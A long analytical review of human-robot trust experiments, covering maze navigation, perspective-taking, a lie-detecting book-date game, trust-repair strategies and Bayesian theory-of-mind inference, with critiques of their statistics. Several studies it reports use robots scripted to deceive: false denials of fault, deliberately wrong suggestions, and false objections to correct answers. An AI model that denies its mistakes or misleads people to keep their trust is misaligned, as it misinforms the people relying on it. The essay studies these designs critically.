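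It is also unclear how mimicry could help participants spot a wrong suggestion. If the robot says "No wall for four metres" and a participant can see a wall there, the participant has caught an error. But "I know you want to get out quickly" is equally true before a good turn and a bad one. If a script adds such lines everywhere, they don't help participants tell which suggestions to refuse, and would probably make them follow both good and bad suggestions more often, or both less often.

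The persona could still have improved people's judgement in two ways. Its lines may have differed between good and bad suggestions, for instance if the robot admitted doubt at the hard junctions. The improvement would then have come from the admission, which a robot with no apparent interest in its partner's mind could also have made. Or the robot's apparent interest in its partner's thinking may have prompted people to think harder about each turn, which would be a real effect of apparent theory of mind.

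### The maze with a real robot

*The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (Romeo, Torre and colleagues, 2025) continued this line of work in a physical maze, but without a theory-of-mind condition. The maze was made of fabric sheets hung in a room of four by five metres, and Pepper searched it for a "treasure" while participants in the next room told the robot where to go. At each of nine junctions, Pepper listed the options and recommended one. At some junctions, chosen beforehand, it recommended the wrong one.

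This version had modest stakes. The researchers told participants that Pepper's battery was limited. Those who found the treasure and got the robot back to the entrance in time received two supermarket vouchers, worth 50 Swedish crowns each, instead of one.

The experiment varied Pepper's voice and what it said after a mistake. In the game, people behaved as if they trusted a state-of-the-art synthetic voice more than Pepper's default voice, but their questionnaire answers indicated the opposite. This is a sharper disagreement than in the Price Game, where the questionnaire only failed to show the difference in behaviour, and it occurred on a task very like the one from 2022. Rajendran thinks behaviour should count for more than self-reports, which is sensible for a study of reliance. But it means that a claim about "decision-making behaviour and trust" needs separate figures for each.

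Pepper could also repair trust after a mistake by justifying the mistake, promising to do better or denying fault. In the wording the researchers piloted, Pepper denied fault by insisting that its sensor readings had been correct, but such a denial does not make its next recommendation more reliable.

Personas are harder to compare in a maze than in the Price Game because a wrong turn soon ends at a wall, so participants learn about the robot's errors as they go, and each decision affects the next. Romeo, Torre and colleagues cite earlier findings that a failure near the start damages trust heavily and that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. Two personas with the same number of errors could therefore get different results if one erred earlier. A fair comparison needs the errors to occur at the same points for everyone, and ideally an analysis of the junctions before the first error,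 where only the persona can have made a difference.

### Vector: the view from above and the view from inside

The follow-up, *Theory of Mind and Trust in Human-Robot Navigation* (McKenna, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), turns from the robot's understanding of the person to the person's understanding of the robot. It proposes an experiment on how trust is influenced by the robot's theory of mind, the complexity of the maze, and the participant's visual perspective-taking, which means working out what someone else can see or how a scene looks from where they are. Visual perspective-taking is related to theory of mind but does not require a concept of false belief.

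*The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes the maze task that came out of this work. Participants help Vector, a palm-sized wheeled robot, find its way out of a maze. They see the maze from above, while Vector sees it only from inside. At each junction, Vector announces the possible routes and the participant picks one aloud. Vector then suggests a route, and the participant makes the final decision.

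The order of these steps is a strength. Participants commit to a route before hearing the suggestion, and the researchers know which route is right, so the researchers could calculate both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. With three or more corridors, they would also have to account for participants who switch from one wrong route to another.

The two viewpoints make the results harder to interpret. Vector's left is the participant's left when it drives away from them, but their right when it drives towards them. A participant who forgets this will judge the wrong corridor, and may mistake a good suggestion for a bad one or the reverse.

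Suppose someone who understands every suggestion would accept 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, at junctions with one right and one wrong corridor. Now suppose they mix up left and right a quarter of the time. They will accept

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5%

of the right suggestions, and

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 90% = 37.5%

of the wrong ones. If half of the suggestions are right, the overall acceptance rate is 55% in both cases. The person's trust in Vector has not changed and neither has the total number of suggestions accepted, yet under-reliance and over-reliance have both gone up. A mix-up can even create a disagreement that does not exist, when the participant says "left" and Vector suggests "right" and both mean the same corridor.

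### The Director Task

This is why McKenna and colleagues planned to measure each participant's perspective-taking separately, with the Director Task. In a typical version, the participant faces a set of shelves holding various objects. A "director" on the other side asks the participant to move objects, but cannot see into some compartments because their backs are closed. If the director asks for the small cup and the smallest cup is in a closed compartment, the participant should move the smallest one that the director can see. Someone who reaches for the hidden cup has answered from their own point of view, much like a child who says that Sally will look in the box.

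The Director Task score could help separate confusion from distrust. If people who do badly on the task refuse more of Vector's correct suggestions, and mainly when it is driving towards them, they are probably misunderstanding it. If they refuse equally often whichever way it faces, distrust is the better explanation.

But the two tasks don't match perfectly. In the Director Task, people work out which objects someone else can see, while in the maze they work out which way is left from where the robot stands, which requires mental rotation. *It's Not You, It's Me*, a review by Samuel, Cole and Eacott of individual differences in perspective taking, found that results vary between tasks and sometimes within the same task, and concluded that people probably use several strategies. Low scores on the Director Task may therefore not predict well who gets lost in the maze. People can also fail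 the Director Task just because they find it hard to ignore a cup they can plainly see, even if they have no trouble understanding other minds.

People's beliefs about the robot may also matter here. In *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (2023), participants followed spoken instructions that made sense from either their own viewpoint or their partner's. They took their own viewpoint more often with a computer partner than with a human one, and more often when the computer seemed modern and capable than when it seemed outdated. This may be because they expected a capable machine to adapt to them.

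If that carries over to robots, apparent theory of mind could backfire in Vector's maze. People who believe that the robot understands their point of view may assume that "left" means their own left, and misjudge more of its suggestions. A robot that actually represented the participant's view could give clearer advice by saying "your left" or naming a landmark visible from above.

The group does not appear to have published results from the Vector experiment. The 2023 article is a proposal and the 2024 article accompanies a video demonstration, so it is still unknown whether perspective-taking affects trust in the maze.

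## A robot that detects lies but makes mistakes: the book-date game

In the Price Game experiment, the robot that misjudged Anne's belief was also the only one that gave a wrong answer, so either fault could have lowered people's trust in it. Rossi, Andriella and colleagues (2022) varied the two faults separately in *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People’s Trust*. Their robot either noticed or missed a lie, then gave a right or wrong answer. They expected theory of mind to reduce the loss of trust after a mistake.

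### An actor who always lies

The experiment took place in a booth at Festival 42, a fantasy festival in Barcelona. It had 123 participants, aged 21 to 76, and 81% of them had little or no experience with robots. Each participant sat next to another player, who was secretly one of the researchers, and across the table from a TIAGo, a one-armed mobile robot. The experimenter controlled the robot in a Wizard of Oz set-up, following a script and deciding only when the robot should deliver each line.

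The robot began as the guesser. It named a book, such as *The War of the Worlds*, and asked the two humans, who both knew the publication date, to help it guess that date. The participant gave a clue, and then the actor gave a false one. In half of the conditions, the robot said it believed the actor had given it a wrong answer on purpose. In the other half, it did not notice the lie. The robot then announced a date, which was right in half of the conditions and wrong in the other half.

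The robot and the participant then chatted about favourite books and "Runaround", the Isaac Asimov story that contains the three laws of robotics. The robot made no mistakes in this chat, which Rossi and colleagues included so that a robot that had given a wrong date could win back some trust.

Finally, the robot and the humans swapped roles. The participant chose between two dates for another book, and the robot always objected: "I believe that the answer that you thought was correct is wrong." It then invited the participant to change their answer. Once the participant and the actor had replied, the robot revealed the correct date.

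### What noticing a lie shows

Recognising a lie requires theory of mind because it means distinguishing what a speaker believes from what they say. Vinanzi and colleagues built their robot's network around the same distinction, which separates a trick from an honest mistake. But a robot could also catch the actor lying just by knowing the book's date. When Rossi and colleagues asked participants whether the robot had already known the answer, 30% said yes and 22% were unsure. Some of them may have taken the remark about the lie as a sign that the robot knew about the books.

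Noticing the lie was itself a success, so a robot that caught the actor lying but gave the wrong date had still got one more thing right than a robot that missed the lie and gave the wrong date. The design therefore separates theory of mind from the accuracy of the robot's answer, but not from competence in general. Adding a group whose robot made some other clever remark, for instance that one of the clue cards was upside down, could have helped separate the two.

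The difference between the robots only weakly affected whether participants thought the robot had detected the lie. Overall, 41% said it had, 29% said it had not and 30% did not know. Answers depended on the condition (χ²(2) = 6.405, p = 0.041), mainly because fewer people said no when the robot had remarked on the lie. The rise in people saying yes was not significant by itself. The 41% who said yes are not a majority, although Rossi and colleagues write that the majority believed the robot could detect the lie. If many participants missed the point of the remark, the experiment probably understates the effect of a more obvious display of theory of mind.

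### Ratings after the game

After the game, participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on two scales, reliability and faith, that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* lists the items. The reliability items include whether the system functions properly and analyses problems consistently. The faith items measure confidence that goes beyond the evidence. One reads, in part, "I believe the system rather than myself", and another describes feeling certain, without any reason to, that the system will solve a hard problem. A high faith score is therefore not clearly good, since some of the items come close to describing over-reliance.

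| Robot in the opening phase | Participants | Perceived reliability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the lie, right date | 31 | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| Noticed the lie, wrong date | 35 | 3.75 | 3.89 |
| Missed the lie, right date | 28 | 4.50 | 3.88 |
| Missed the lie, wrong date | 29 | 2.59 | 3.07 |

The robot with theory of mind, which noticed the lie, was rated 0.77 points higher on reliability (F(1,119) = 6.643, p = 0.011) and about 0.9 points higher on faith (F(1,119) = 12.551, p = 0.001). Getting the date wrong lowered the reliability rating by 1.52 points (F(1,119) = 25.676, p < 0.001), about twice the effect of noticing the lie, and the faith rating by about 0.9 points (F(1,119) = 12.306, p = 0.001).

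Rossi and colleagues also conclude that people judged the erring robot with theory of mind more reliable than the flawless one without it. Their averages show the opposite, with 3.75 for the erring robot and 4.50 for the flawless one. A test based on the published confidence intervals gives roughly p = 0.08 for this gap, so it may be due to chance, but nothing supports the claim that the erring robot was rated higher. Ratings of faith in the two robots were nearly identical, at 3.89 and 3.88. The averages do support the narrower claim that, among robots that gave the wrong date, people thought better of the one that had noticed the lie.

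This result does not show that theory of mind protected the robot's ratings against mistakes, which is the effect the researchers were looking for. If it did, a mistake should lower the ratings less when the robot had noticed the lie. Reliability ratings followed that pattern, since the wrong date lowered them by 1.13 points with theory of mind and 1.91 without it, but the difference between the two drops was not significant (p = 0.194). Faith ratings dropped slightly more with theory of mind (0.99 against 0.82). The simplest reading is that noticing the lie raised the robot's ratings whether or not it went on to make a mistake.

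Participants also rated the robot after it had revealed the date in the final phase. By then, anyone whose first choice had been right knew that the robot had wrongly objected to it, so to them even the "flawless" robot had made a mistake. These people were presumably spread across all four groups, so this should not favour either kind of robot, but it makes the comparison between erring and flawless robots less clear.

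### Three-quarters gave way

When the robot objected, 93 of the 123 participants (75.6%) changed their answer. In the Price Game, people had switched in only 45% of disagreements, even with the robot that passed the false-belief test.

The rules of the game may explain much of this. Pepper offered an opinion about the price of a gas refill in the Price Game, whereas TIAGo, in the final phase, was the player who knows the answer and told participants that theirs was wrong. The obvious reason to refuse was a suspicion that TIAGo was bluffing, and participants had just watched an actor in the same role lie. Their decision therefore depended largely on whether they thought TIAGo was being honest, and neither rating scale covers honesty.

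Theory of mind might even lower trust in a robot, because a robot that understands lying may seem more capable of lying. Participants were asked only one relevant question, whether the robot had lied to them. Their answers did not differ significantly between robots that had noticed the actor's lie and robots that had missed it (p = 0.288). Overall, 27% said yes and 26.5% were unsure.

Rossi and colleagues tested whether theory of mind made people more likely to change their answer and found no significant effect (F(2,118) = 1.412, p = 0.248). They describe this as a test of the interaction between the experimental conditions, which means it tested whether the effect of noticing the lie depended on the robot making a mistake, not whether noticing the lie had an effect overall. They tested each factor separately for the ratings, but they report no such tests for behaviour and don't say how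 often people in each of the four groups changed their answer. The paper therefore gives too little detail to say how large an effect the experiment could have missed in each group.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive a direct comparison would have been. There were 66 people with a robot that noticed the lie and 57 with one that missed it, and each made a single yes-or-no decision. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is

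√(0.756 × 0.244 × (1/66 + 1/57)) ≈ 0.078

A difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 22 percentage points, to have an 80% chance of being detected. A gap like the 14 points in the Price Game would more likely than not have gone undetected.

Participants also relied on the robot more than their ratings would suggest. Mean faith in the robot across all participants was 3.95, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, yet three out of four had just taken the robot's word over their own.

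### The people who gave up a correct answer

As with Pepper's disagreements in the Price Game, the robot's objection was right exactly when the participant was wrong. Rossi and colleagues state that only 30% of participants guessed the date correctly, which must refer to their first guesses. If it referred to their final answers, at least 56 people would have had to abandon a correct date, which does not fit the paper's other figures.

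About 37 people (30%) were therefore right at first and 86 were wrong. That is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the false date probably seemed more plausible. The robot's objection was good advice for about 70% of participants, and someone who knew nothing about the book did well to accept it.

What happened to the 37 is less clear. The paper says that "30% of the participants" agreed to change even though they had guessed correctly, but it does not specify which group the 30% is taken from. The possible readings lead to very different conclusions.

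| If the figure means 30% of... | Right answers given up (of 37) | Wrong answers dropped (of 86) | Correct at the end (of 123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| those who were right at first | 11 (30%) | 82 (95%) | 108 (88%) |
| those who changed their answer | 28 (76%) | 65 (76%) | 74 (60%) |
| all participants | 37 (100%) | 56 (65%) | 56 (46%) |

If 30% of those who were right changed their answers, participants were very good at judging when to listen to the robot, because they kept most of their right answers and dropped nearly all of their wrong ones. If 30% of those who changed their answers had been right, participants changed at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, as one would expect if they had no idea about the date. If the figure covers all participants, which is the literal meaning of the sentence, everyone who had the right answer abandoned it, while 30 people with the wrong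 answer kept it. That is hard to believe, and the second reading seems more likely, but the published text doesn't make clear which is correct.

Relative self-reliance (the share of initially right answers that people kept) is 70%, 24% or 0%, depending on the reading. Even the correct figure would be an average over all four groups, so it would not show whether theory of mind made people more or less able to resist wrong advice. That would require knowing how many people in each group were right at first and how many of those changed their answers.

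In informal interviews after the game, people who had guessed correctly said they felt deceived by the robot and resented it. Their reaction was reasonable, since the robot had told them it believed their answer was wrong, in a game where it was supposed to know. This is a problem for an experiment on trust, because the ratings that followed may partly reflect annoyance at the trick.

### Novelty, fun and low stakes

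Rossi and colleagues offer two explanations for why so many people gave way. Hardly any of them had dealt with a robot before, so novelty and fun may have influenced their decision. Getting the date wrong also had no bad consequences, so participants may have paid little attention to the choice and just enjoyed the encounter. Both explanations are plausible for visitors to a fantasy festival, but the experiment did not vary participants' experience with robots or the consequences of a wrong date.

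Other work gives some support to the low-stakes explanation. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people followed a robot's advice mainly when they thought the decision had little impact. It also notes that experiments on conformity to groups of robots have had inconsistent results, so the three-quarters figure may not hold in other experiments.

Novelty is less convincing as a full explanation. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), high-school students answered questions, heard a robot argue for an answer, and could then revise their own. They switched to the robot's answer in 117 of 139 disagreements (84%), including 34 in which the robot was wrong. They kept their own answer only 22 times, so the robot was wrong in at most 56 disagreements, and students accepted its wrong answer in at least 61% of those. They switched more often on difficult questions.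 Students with more experience of ChatGPT and similar systems were more likely to side with the robot, even when it was wrong. If students switched mainly because talking machines were unfamiliar, we would expect those with more chatbot experience to side with the robot less often, though experience with chatbots is not the same as experience with robots.

Rossi and colleagues suggest letting participants lose money in future studies. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, did so online with 326 people, though their robot had no theory of mind. Before each video of a robot arm trying to put a water bottle in the bin, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the participant's confidence in it into a score from −5 (very sure of the coin) to 5 (very sure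 of the robot). The score fell by an average of 3.40 points after participants watched the robot push the bottle about without gripping it, but by only 0.67 after they watched it put a stapler in the bin instead. The effect of failure type fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.068).

If the difference is real, it matters for the book-date game, because giving a wrong date is more like picking up the wrong object than dropping the right one. Some participants gave the robot credit for handling the stapler well, and people may be similarly generous to a robot that misremembers a date while conversing fluently.

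### Winning trust back by doing the job

The chat about Asimov was meant to give the erring robot a second chance. The paper's abstract describes a "loss and regain of trust", but the design cannot show whether the chat restored any trust, because every group had the chat and participants did not rate the robot between the wrong date and the chat. Any recovery was far from complete, since participants still rated the robots that had given a wrong date 1.52 points lower on reliability.

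A robot can regain trust quickly by later succeeding at the task it failed. After two videos in which the robot put the bottle in the bin, 310 of the 326 participants of Violette and colleagues bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, even though it had not apologised or explained anything. Those who had first seen an outright failure remained a little warier than the others (3.88 against 4.58), but they too were more confident in the robot than before they had seen any video. This is largely good calibration, because a robot's recent successes at a task are evidence about its next attempt, whereas pleasant conversation about books is much weaker evidence that a robot knows publication dates.

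Repeated mistakes have the opposite effect, even when the robot has theory of mind. In a follow-up from the Naples group, Rossi, Esposito and colleagues (2023), in *ERROR*, had 37 people play a card-matching memory game with a robot that kept track of which cards they had turned over. For 17 of them, the robot deliberately made a fifth of its suggestions wrong. The more wrong suggestions people received, the less they accepted its advice (a rank correlation of −0.483, p < 0.001), and those with the deceptive robot rated it lower on both reliability (p = 0.011) and faith (p = 0.046). Here people found out about each mistake as soon as they turned the card. Since all 37 had a robot with theory of mind, we cannot tell from this experiment whether they would have stopped following a simpler robot's advice sooner. The paper also does not report separately how often people refused wrong suggestions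 and how often they refused right ones.

### Apologies, denials and promises

TIAGo did not comment on its own wrong date. Many researchers have tried to repair trust with a few words after a mistake, with mixed results. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) asked whether the results depend on how much of a mind people see in the robot. They measured this mind attribution, and the robot itself had no theory of mind, despite the paper's title.

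They recruited 400 people online for a task in a virtual warehouse. A robot picked ten boxes one after another, and the participant compared the serial number on each with the number on a screen, then approved or rejected it. Participants gained a point for each correct decision and lost one for each mistake, and the top scorers received a $5 bonus. The robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. Depending on the group, it then did one of the following:

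- apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time")
- denied the mistake, insisting that it had picked the correct box and that something else must have gone wrong
- promised to do better next time
- said nothing

A fifth group had a robot that made no mistakes.

After a short training round and before any of these mistakes, participants filled in a questionnaire rating the robot on two aspects of mind: *conscious experience*, the capacity to feel things such as fear, pain or regret, and *intentional agency*, the capacity to plan, reason and act on goals. Esterwood and Robert expected every kind of repair to work better on participants who rated the robot higher on either one. An apology seems empty from something that cannot feel regret, as does a promise from something that cannot form intentions.

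The outcome was the change in a participant's trust from before each mistake to after the robot's response. The slopes below show how much more favourable that change was for each additional point of perceived conscious experience.

| Robot's response | Slope | p (slope differs from zero) | Difference from silence | p (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.15 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Apology | 0.44 | < 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.025 |
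| Denial | 0.32 | < 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.147 |
| Promise | −0.01 | 0.91 | −0.16 | 0.276 |

Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies and denials work better on people who credit the robot with feelings. The evidence is reasonable for apologies but weak for denials. People who credited the robot with feelings also tended to lose less trust when it said nothing, and this relationship was not significantly stronger for denials. Only the apology did more than silence, which is the right test of a repair. Even that result is one significant interaction out of six, and adding all six to the statistical model improved its fit only modestly (p = 0.04).

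Perceived agency made no significant difference to how well any of the repairs worked, even promises, where one would most expect it to matter. The researchers suggest that people may hold a robot that acts on intentions more responsible for its mistakes, which could cancel out any benefit.

Detecting lies in the book-date game requires reasoning about other people, which is much closer to agency than to feeling. If the warehouse result carries over, showing that it can detect lies would not help a robot gain much from an apology, but seeming hurt by the lie might. The silent group is the closest match to TIAGo, which made its mistake without comment. In that group, neither agency nor feeling had a clear effect on how much trust people lost, which fits the lack of firm evidence that theory of mind reduced the loss of trust after TIAGo's mistake.

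In the warehouse experiment, Esterwood and Robert measured mind attribution but did not manipulate it, so people who see feelings in robots may differ in some other way that makes them more forgiving. They controlled for a general tendency to trust, but not for other differences, such as a liking for robots. They also replaced 296 people who had failed attention checks, a large number compared with the 400 they kept.

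The experiment also does not show whether the robot deserved to be forgiven. It picked the wrong box one time in three until the end, whatever it said in between. Its denials were false, as anyone could see by comparing the serial numbers, and it broke each of its first two promises three boxes later. Esterwood and Robert acknowledge that an effective repair can lead people to trust a robot when they should not, and that designing a robot to seem capable of feeling may be deceptive. The task could have measured over-reliance, when people approved a wrong box, and under-reliance, when they rejected a right one, but the analysis covers only the trust questionnaire.

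A robot's vague admission of a fault may do as much for trust as a precise one. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people solved shape puzzles with a robot. They trusted it about as much when it apologised because "something might have gone wrong" as when it named the fault and fixed it. Showing awareness had a clear benefit when the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, but not when it had frozen for 15 seconds. TIAGo at the festival showed awareness of somebody else's lie but not of its own mistake, which would probably have been more useful to a person deciding whether to follow its advice.

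Across studies, robots regain little trust through words alone. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, describes a meta-analysis in which Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 experiments with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall benefit compared with saying nothing was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful". A World Economic Forum article (2023) reports their related finding that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three mistakes. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), another online experiment with repeated violations of trust, offering compensation was the most effective response.

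## A robot that tracks beliefs and desires: the simulated tidying task

In the book-date game, the researchers had scripted TIAGo to notice the actor's lie. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote a program that estimates what a person believes and wants, and tried out the idea with a simulated robot that tidies away two toys after a swap the person has not seen. They predicted that a robot that considered both beliefs and desires would seem to have the most advanced theory of mind. They also expected people to find this robot the most transparent, meaning they could understand and anticipate its actions, and to trust the most transparent robot most.

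### Working backwards from an action

The program builds on the method set out in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011). A later paper, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), illustrates it with a hungry student whose campus has two parking spots for food trucks. As he leaves his office, he sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although no Mexican truck is present.

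A program can reach the same conclusion. It starts with a list of the combinations of belief and desire that the person might have, each with a prior probability, which is how likely it is before the person does anything. For each combination, it then works out how likely the person would be to act as they did. Baker and colleagues assume that people notice what is in their line of sight, update their beliefs sensibly and usually take an efficient route to what they want. Finally, the program multiplies the two numbers for each combination and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

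P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Researchers usually choose the list of possible beliefs and desires themselves, though newer systems such as *AutoToM* (2025) build and adjust the model automatically.

Baker and colleagues compared the model's estimates with the average judgements of 16 people in 73 versions of the food-truck scene. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version of the model that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were did fairly well on desires (0.72), but its estimates of his beliefs were essentially uncorrelated with people's judgements (−0.02). A simple formula based on the direction of the student's movements matched people's judgements of his beliefs about as well as the full model (0.77), but did worse on his desires (0.62).

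### An example with two toys

Suppose a person sees a teddy bear on the left side of a room and a ball on the right. Someone then swaps the toys without the person seeing. The person asks a robot to start on the left, and the robot has to work out which toy they want first.

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot starts out 90% sure that the person still believes the teddy is on the left, and considers the person equally likely to want either toy. It assumes that 95% of the time, people name the side where they believe their preferred toy is.

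| Person believes the teddy is on the... | Person wants first | Prior | Chance of saying "left" | Prior × chance | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | teddy | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 85.5% |
| left | ball | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 4.5% |
| right | teddy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| right | ball | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 9.5% |

The products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The two rows in which the person wants the teddy add up to 86%. A robot that knew about the swap but could not represent false beliefs would assume the person knew too. It would interpret "left" as a request for the ball with 95% confidence, and would probably be wrong.

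The robot reaches the left side, reports that the ball is there and asks whether to take it or try the other side. If the person believes the report and sends the robot to the other side, the probability that they want the teddy rises to 99%. If they believe the report and tell the robot to take the ball, the probability falls to 24%. But someone who tells the robot to take the toy may have ignored the report. If the robot assumes a 50% chance of this, the probability falls only to 79%.

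Angelopoulos and colleagues ran their program on a similar case, in which a simulated user wanted the ball, heard that the teddy bear was there instead, and told the robot to take it anyway. The program inferred that the user still wanted the ball and kept their false belief until they saw the robot carrying the teddy bear. This inference was correct because the researchers had decided what the user wanted. A real person who gave the same answer might have understood the report and not minded which toy came first.

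### What the hierarchical version adds

Three members of the group had already written a simpler program, described in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023). It tracked a person looking for a toy that someone else might have moved from one box to another, and inferred where the person believed the toy was and whether they wanted it. The researchers tested the program on 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to a box, and then tried it on a Pepper robot with two human actors.

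In the tidying task, the robot moves the toys while the person watches and gives instructions. The program therefore has to infer the person's beliefs and also plan the robot's actions, which change the world those beliefs are about. With two toys and several locations, there are soon too many possible situations to plan for all at once.

The hierarchical version divides the job into four sub-tasks: collect the first toy, deliver it, collect the second and deliver that. It scores each possible action as

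Q = V + C

where V is the reward the robot can expect within the current sub-task, and C is the reward it can expect from completing the sub-task and going on to the next. One benefit is that the program can reuse what it learns in one sub-task in another. It also receives a small reward for moving towards the toy that the person prefers. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, ignoring the discount for later rewards, each step closer would be worth 1/(10 + 10) = 0.05. The researchers trained the program for 10,000 rounds and swapped the toys in half of them.

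"Hierarchical" refers to this division of the job, not to beliefs about other beliefs. The program represents what the person believes about the toys, but not what the person thinks the robot knows.

The program estimates what a person believed at a given moment using evidence from before and after that moment. This works well for reviewing a finished task, since the student's wish for Mexican food becomes clear only when he turns back. But a robot deciding what to say halfway through a task has only the earlier evidence.

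Angelopoulos and colleagues checked these estimates on two scenarios they set up themselves. They do not report comparing the estimates with what real people believed or wanted.

### Four robots in the fog

The researchers then recruited 164 people for an online study through e-mail lists and social media, of whom 110 met the requirements and finished it. Nearly three-quarters had previous experience with robots and 24 had a doctorate, so the sample was not typical of the public.

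Participants first saw a room with a teddy bear on the left and a ball on the right, and had to state where each toy was as an attention check. Fog then covered the room, and the program swapped the toys. A robot that looked like the film character Wall-E asked every participant whether to pick up the object on the left or the right. What the robot did next depended on which of its four versions the participant had.

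| Robot | Takes account of | What it says | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Beliefs and desires | "It appears that someone has relocated the teddy bear and the ball." It then asks whether to take this toy or go to the other location. | Goes to the chosen side, then follows the participant's answer |
| C2 | Beliefs only | It reports that "someone has changed the location of the teddy bear with the ball". | Takes the toy it finds at the first location |
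| C3 | Desires only | "I am picking up the object that you suggested to pick up first." | Takes the toy on the chosen side |
| C4 | Neither | "I am picking up the object." | Takes the toy on the side the participant did not choose |

The researchers wrote these lines in advance. All participants had seen where the toys were at first and none had seen the swap, so anyone paying attention had the same false belief. A robot that announced the swap to everybody would have behaved exactly like C1 or C2 without estimating anything. Like the earlier experiments with scripted robots, the study therefore cannot show whether the inference program makes a robot more helpful.

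The researchers could have tested the program itself by letting half of the participants see the swap. A robot that tracked beliefs would then have told only those who had not seen it, while a robot with a fixed script would have told everyone.

The swap also makes it hard to say which robots respected participants' desires. Someone who wanted the teddy bear first would have chosen the left, where the ball now was. If the robots behaved as the paper describes, C3, which supposedly followed people's desires, went left, took the ball and announced that it was the object the participant had suggested, while C4, which supposedly ignored them, went right and took the teddy bear. C3 respected the participant's choice of side but didn't fetch the toy they wanted.

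Even C1 made limited use of its information. If it had combined the person's belief with their request, as in the example above, it would have inferred that they wanted the teddy bear and could have offered to fetch it from the other side. Instead, it asked an open question. This was a sensible precaution, but C1 could have asked the question knowing only that the toys had moved, without working out which one the person wanted.

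### Ratings of mind and transparency

After the task, participants answered four questions about the robot's apparent theory of mind on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the extent to which the robot was aware of what they knew about the map, picked up the item they had wanted, understood them, and helped them understand the changes in the room.

Three more questions measured transparency:

- *legibility*: how far participants understood what the robot was doing
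- *predictability*: how far they could predict what it would do next
- *expectability*: how far it behaved as they expected

The researchers combined these three answers into a single score. The weights (0.327, 0.341 and 0.332) are so similar that the score is practically a plain average. Participants also completed the MDMT trust questionnaire.

The table shows the p-values for all six pairs of robots. A dash means the researchers report no significant difference. In every pair with a significant difference, the robot named first scored higher.

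| Pair | Perceived theory of mind | Transparency | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | – | – | – | – |
| C1 and C3 | 0.045 | < 0.001 | – | – |
| C1 and C4 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | – | – |
| C2 and C3 | – | 0.008 | – | – |
| C2 and C4 | < 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| C3 and C4 | – | – | – | – |

C1 scored above C3 and C4 on perceived theory of mind and transparency, but not significantly above C2, so adding desires to beliefs made no clear difference to either rating. The researchers describe their first two hypotheses as partially supported.

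The score for perceived theory of mind partly measures whether the robot mentioned the swap, because a quarter of it comes from the question about changes in the room, and only C1 and C2 told participants about any change. On the question closest to the definition of theory of mind, whether the robot was aware of what the participant knew, C1 scored significantly higher than C4 (p = 0.007). No other pair differed significantly, so C2, which was supposed to track beliefs, did not seem significantly more aware of them than the two robots that ignored them.

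The transparency results contain an obvious printing error. The paper reports t(57) = 4.547 for three comparisons but gives a different p-value for each. The number in brackets depends on how many people were in the two groups and, judging by the paper's other tests, should be 49 for C2 against C3 and 55 for C2 against C4. The overall pattern is still credible because, in separate tests, C1 and C2 both behaved more as participants expected than C3 and C4 did (p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.016).

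Participants who rated the robot as more transparent also tended to credit it with more theory of mind (r = 0.607). Angelopoulos and colleagues interpret this to mean that a robot becomes more transparent as its theory of mind improves. But the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, so their general impression of the robot would shift both in the same direction. Hearing about the swap could also have raised both ratings.

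### The most transparent robot was not the most trusted

Trust differed significantly only between C2 and C4. If these two groups were about equal in size, the difference was roughly d = 0.67 for performance trust and d = 0.76 for moral trust. C1 had the highest transparency score but did not differ significantly from any other robot in trust. The results therefore did not confirm the hypothesis that people would trust the most transparent robot most.

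Even the advantage of C2 over C4 is uncertain. With six possible pairs of robots, there are six chances for a random difference to look significant. A standard safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008

Only the result for moral trust (p = 0.006) remains significant after correction for multiple tests. If the two trust scales count as twelve tests, the threshold falls to about 0.004 and neither result is significant. The researchers applied this correction to several other comparisons but do not mention applying it to trust.

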